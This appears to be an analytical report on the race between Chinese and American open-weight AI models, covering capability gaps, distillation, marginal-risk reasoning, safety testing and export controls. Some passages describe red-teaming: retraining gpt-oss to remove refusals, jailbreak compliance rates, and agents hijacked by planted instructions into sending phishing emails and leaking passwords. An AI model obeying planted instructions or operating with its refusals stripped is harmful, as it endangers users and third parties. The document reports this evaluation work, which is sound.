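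Much of this is due to price. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) lists a million output tokens at $0.87 for DeepSeek V4, $15 for Kimi K3 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Longpre and colleagues decided against relying on it because it has a limited selection of users and models, skewed towards models that developers cannot get through an API elsewhere. Its figures also leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

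### How far behind the best closed models?

Popularity among open models is weak evidence of who has the most capable AI. When gpt-oss came out, the testing firm Artificial Analysis rated the larger model the most intelligent American open-weight model but placed it behind R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, as Interconnect noted in an update. The result was respectable for a model that uses about a seventh as many parameters per token as R1, but China still had the best open models.

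Kimi K3 briefly seemed to have caught up with closed models. Within hours of its launch in July 2026, it took first place for front-end coding on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one. It also tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). But a model can win these votes without being reliable on long or difficult work.

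Broader tests show a larger gap. Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro scored 46 to 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, 11 to 12 points below the leading closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). That is about a fifth lower, which is hard to reconcile with the gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record", in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an October article in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. A percentage difference depends heavily on the test, and it can look tiny when most leading models score close to the maximum.

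The gap is easier to interpret when measured in time. Epoch AI calculates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A Mozilla report in September gave the same figure for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions are secret. It also finds that the lag was smallest around R1's release. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

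All these estimates compare models that testers can use. Anthropic gives only selected organisations access to Mythos 5, the model behind Fable 5. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Amodei has a commercial interest in that lead, but his estimate is in line with the private benchmarks.

R1 therefore seems to have come unusually close to the best closed models, and its successors have not clearly done so again. Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects (unrelated to Interconnect), describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up". Once they can do a task, they make it cheap, but by then the best closed models are doing more valuable ones.

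### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials say Chinese labs have kept up partly by training on American models' answers. The suspicion began with R1, when Goldman reported signs that DeepSeek had used outputs from OpenAI's o1. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers say they trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. They say some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but deny adding such answers on purpose.

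Anthropic has since accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba of "illicit" distillation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, in an advisory alleging distillation on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

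The importance of distillation is disputed. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason for the narrower gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors.

Distillation can be powerful. In DeepSeek's own experiment, training on R1's answers improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model far more than reinforcement learning alone did. But that was a small model learning from a much larger one, and the gain should shrink as the student's ability approaches the teacher's. Moonshot also could not have relied much on Fable 5 for K3, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only five weeks earlier and temporary American export controls took it off the market for part of that time.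 Moonshot could have learned from earlier American models, but that would do more to explain a lag of several months than to explain catching up. Distillation also cannot explain the sparse architectures that let Chinese labs train large models on limited hardware, because a model's answers don't reveal its design.

### America's other open models

OpenAI has not followed gpt-oss with a new open-weight flagship. Its release page lists only closed models and products for autumn 2026, up to early November, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and an image generator. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI open-sourced the software behind its coding agent in July, but not a new model.

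Nvidia has been more persistent than OpenAI in releasing open models, and it has a reason OpenAI lacks, since it sells the chips that companies need to run their own models. Its Nemotron models had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, ahead of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit lab, with 14.8 million and IBM with 8.6 million. Adjusted for model size, early downloads of Nemotron 3 Super almost kept pace with those of gpt-oss-120b. All the newer American publishers together had about 56 million downloads, well under half of what Qwen had in February 2026 alone.

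Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026, the day before Moonshot launched K3. The company designed the open-weight model for customers who want to adapt it extensively. It used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to produce some of the early data for the later stages of Inkling's training.

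## What has the race done to the governance of AI safety?

In June 2026 the American government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, then allowed Anthropic to restore it on 1 July. A similar order could not withdraw Kimi K3, because Moonshot cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's protection against misuse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block dangerous ones, ban users and fix its safeguards when someone gets around them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers permanently lose these options once they publish the weights.

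Developers therefore have to settle most safety questions about an open model before they release it. Chinese competition has affected how they do this by changing what they compare their models with.

### Marginal risk and OpenAI's worst-case study

One way to judge a release is by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. On this view, withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can already download an equally capable one, and it deprives honest users of a model they could run privately and adapt to their own work.

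OpenAI used this reasoning for gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out, before the August 2025 release, how dangerous a skilled attacker could make the larger model. Other developers had mostly reported how often their released models refused unsafe requests, which is little guide to what an attacker could do by retraining the model first. The OpenAI team assumed an attacker with good technical knowledge and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

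The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to do as well as possible on biology questions with the help of a web browser, and another on cybersecurity puzzles. They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

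OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it thinks a model could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving novices real help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models in biology, though often by a small margin. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

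Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but did not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They also said they had relied more on the comparison with existing models than in earlier OpenAI releases, because OpenAI could do so little after publication.

All three open models in that comparison were Chinese. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. If Chinese labs had kept their best models closed, gpt-oss would probably have looked like a larger step. But OpenAI might still have released it, since the comparison with o3 did not depend on what Chinese labs had published.

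The study's biology tests measure knowledge and problem-solving on paper, mostly with harmless questions, and can't show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The cyber training data included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also didn't retrain the Chinese models as it had gpt-oss, so it underestimated what an attacker could get out of them. This made gpt-oss look worse by comparison, which strengthens the conclusion that it added little risk. The models already in circulation were also more dangerous than their scores suggested.

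Equal scores don't guarantee equal risk. The team acknowledged that it had not measured how easy each model is to run or retrain. A model that scores no higher than the best available models could still give many more people access to those abilities if it runs on far less hardware, as gpt-oss-120b does compared with R1.

### How small steps add up

The main objection to marginal risk concerns what happens over many releases. Suppose 100 on some scale marks a seriously dangerous model, and the best open model scores 60. A lab publishes one that scores 65 and points out, correctly, that it has added only 5. The next lab starts from 65. After eight such releases the best open model scores 100, although no lab took a step larger than the first:

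60 + (8 × 5) = 100

Wallace and colleagues give the same warning and say developers should also consider absolute risk. An absolute limit would stop the sequence at whatever level the labs set, but only if every leading lab observed it. Once one lab publishes a model above the limit, its rivals can truthfully say that their own models add little risk, and if they hold back, they lose users without making anyone safer.

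A race makes this worse because new models arrive every few weeks, from companies in countries that don't share a regulator. Marginal risk may still be the right measure for any single release, but someone also has to keep track of the total risk, and a lab deciding on its own release has little reason to.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them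 from the user's task. In the simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords.

The announcement was partly political. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the differences are large, and R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models.

For companies that use these models, the hijacking result is more worrying than the 94% figure, because a hijacked agent harms a user who has done nothing wrong and may not know that the model is vulnerable. The 94% figure matters less for determined attackers, who could also retrain gpt-oss to comply, as OpenAI had just demonstrated.

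CAISI has since tested other Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safeguards in the most detail. CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 together and published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the weights were due to be released.

| Model and date of results | Tester | Capability | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | CAISI | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | No results, apart from political censorship |
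| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | CAISI | About eight months behind the best American models | No results |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | CAISI | Cyber skills similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026 | Refused most openly malicious cyber questions, but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network; the best American models averaged 28.5 | Did not prevent attempts to build exploits |

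Chinese safeguards appear to have improved in places. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, although it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which its average does not show. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations.

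AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare. Companies with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities, without the safeguards, from open models. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

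Attackers also gain from low prices. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

By November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining security-testing software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency said they were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, more cheaply and more persistently.

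That is evidence of harm, but it doesn't show how much of the harm depends on open weights. Illegal resellers offer access to models that run on someone else's servers, so some of these attackers would have had an alternative to open weights. The agency's description also doesn't fit the fear behind most marginal-risk studies, that a model will give attackers abilities they couldn't otherwise get. An open model can increase the danger just by making ordinary attacks cheaper.

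### Disclosure and outside scrutiny

OpenAI published safety results for gpt-oss along with the weights. DeepSeek published its results for R1 eight months after the model's release, in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. The company rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as an older version of GPT-4o, and said its risk-control system improved on that. People who download R1 don't get that protection unless they build something similar.

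Z.ai did not report any results on safeguards, resistance to hijacking or cyber capabilities for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI. It was more careful with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026 it announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two cyber benchmarks and worked with vetted security partners during the delay, as described in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable models to find and exploit security flaws.

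Two weeks is short compared with the months of preparation AISI describes. But a Chinese lab had publicly accepted that a model could be too capable to publish immediately, and it delayed a release while its rivals were moving quickly. Three days later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art. OpenAI has a commercial reason to worry about such models, though its own tests of gpt-oss had also raised the possibility that future open models would be dangerous.

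Supporters of open weights argue that publication lets outsiders check a model without relying on its developer. Tests of Chinese models support this. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not refuse access or substitute a better-behaved version. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests that the security company ran on its own copy of K3. It found the model especially good at turning partial access to a system into a complete attack. When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 before its weights came out, they could run only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

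Some safety research also needs the weights, including part of the work of AISI's own Model Transparency team. Independent testing can also correct a developer's claims. V4 Pro was about two months behind the best American models according to DeepSeek's figures, but about eight months behind according to CAISI, which used some non-public tests. Testers could have made this correction through an API, without the weights.

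Scrutiny helps less when testers find something dangerous, because even if Moonshot publishes a safer version of K3, people who prefer the old one can keep it.

### Washington: promotion, then threats

The US government was cautious about restricting open weights even before R1. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring them but not restricting them for the time being. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and promoted open-weight models. It also directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, which led to the DeepSeek tests.

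Meanwhile, officials were privately discussing restrictions on Chinese models. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered in 2025 putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have barred American companies from dealing with them without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who opposed new regulation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 appeared, and the idea of a ban returned.

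The administration then tried to support open models while threatening the Chinese companies that make the best ones. In July 2026 it accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in such cases, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Because these threats rest on intellectual property, they might deter some distillation, but they do nothing about a dangerous model trained without copying.

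The Trump administration's voluntary safety framework lets companies submit closed models for government review before release, but says that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of "a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

That fear has some basis. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, and a source close to the administration told Axios that the labs or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. Lawfare, a law and security publication, points out that capable open models undermine those companies' business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed security concerns about Chinese models and said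 that excellent open-source models "should be used", as quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Nvidia has a commercial interest too. These interests don't settle whether the risks are real, so the government institutes' tests deserve more weight.

By November, US officials had taken no punitive action against a Chinese AI company, and the most concrete proposal was a mild disclosure requirement. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that officials were considering making companies announce on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would include Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and says it runs its Chinese models only through approved American providers. A US government website had also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

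### Beijing's rules and the limits of control

Chinese officials have also considered restrictions, mainly to keep valuable technology at home. They began closed-door talks in June 2026 about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

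The draft controls of October were much milder. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they list 23 AI technologies and cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreign customers' use of a model through an API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The strictest provisions ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive state data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The commerce ministry says that preventing misuse is one of its aims, but because of the exemption, the controls would do nothing about models that attackers can already download.

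China's domestic safety rules have a similar gap. Its main regulation on generative AI, in force since August 2023, applies to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They must control what their models produce, and those whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The regulation exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering such a service, and it sets no separate test for publishing weights. The rules therefore apply to DeepSeek's chatbot in China but not to a person running R1 on a computer in another country.

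An American ban would be hard to enforce for the same reason, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out. It could stop Airbnb and the companies that host models for it, because they have offices, contracts and reputations to protect, but it would have little effect on a criminal running a copy on a rented server.

Governments can exert some control over the largest models through the companies that host them. Even compressed to four bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, or the memory of about 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals have that much hardware, so most people will use K3 through a company that a regulator could require to monitor its customers. But Alibaba's open 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, compressed the same way, would take up about 13.5 gigabytes and could run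 on a good home computer. Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach OpenAI's "High" level of risk if progress continues at a similar pace.
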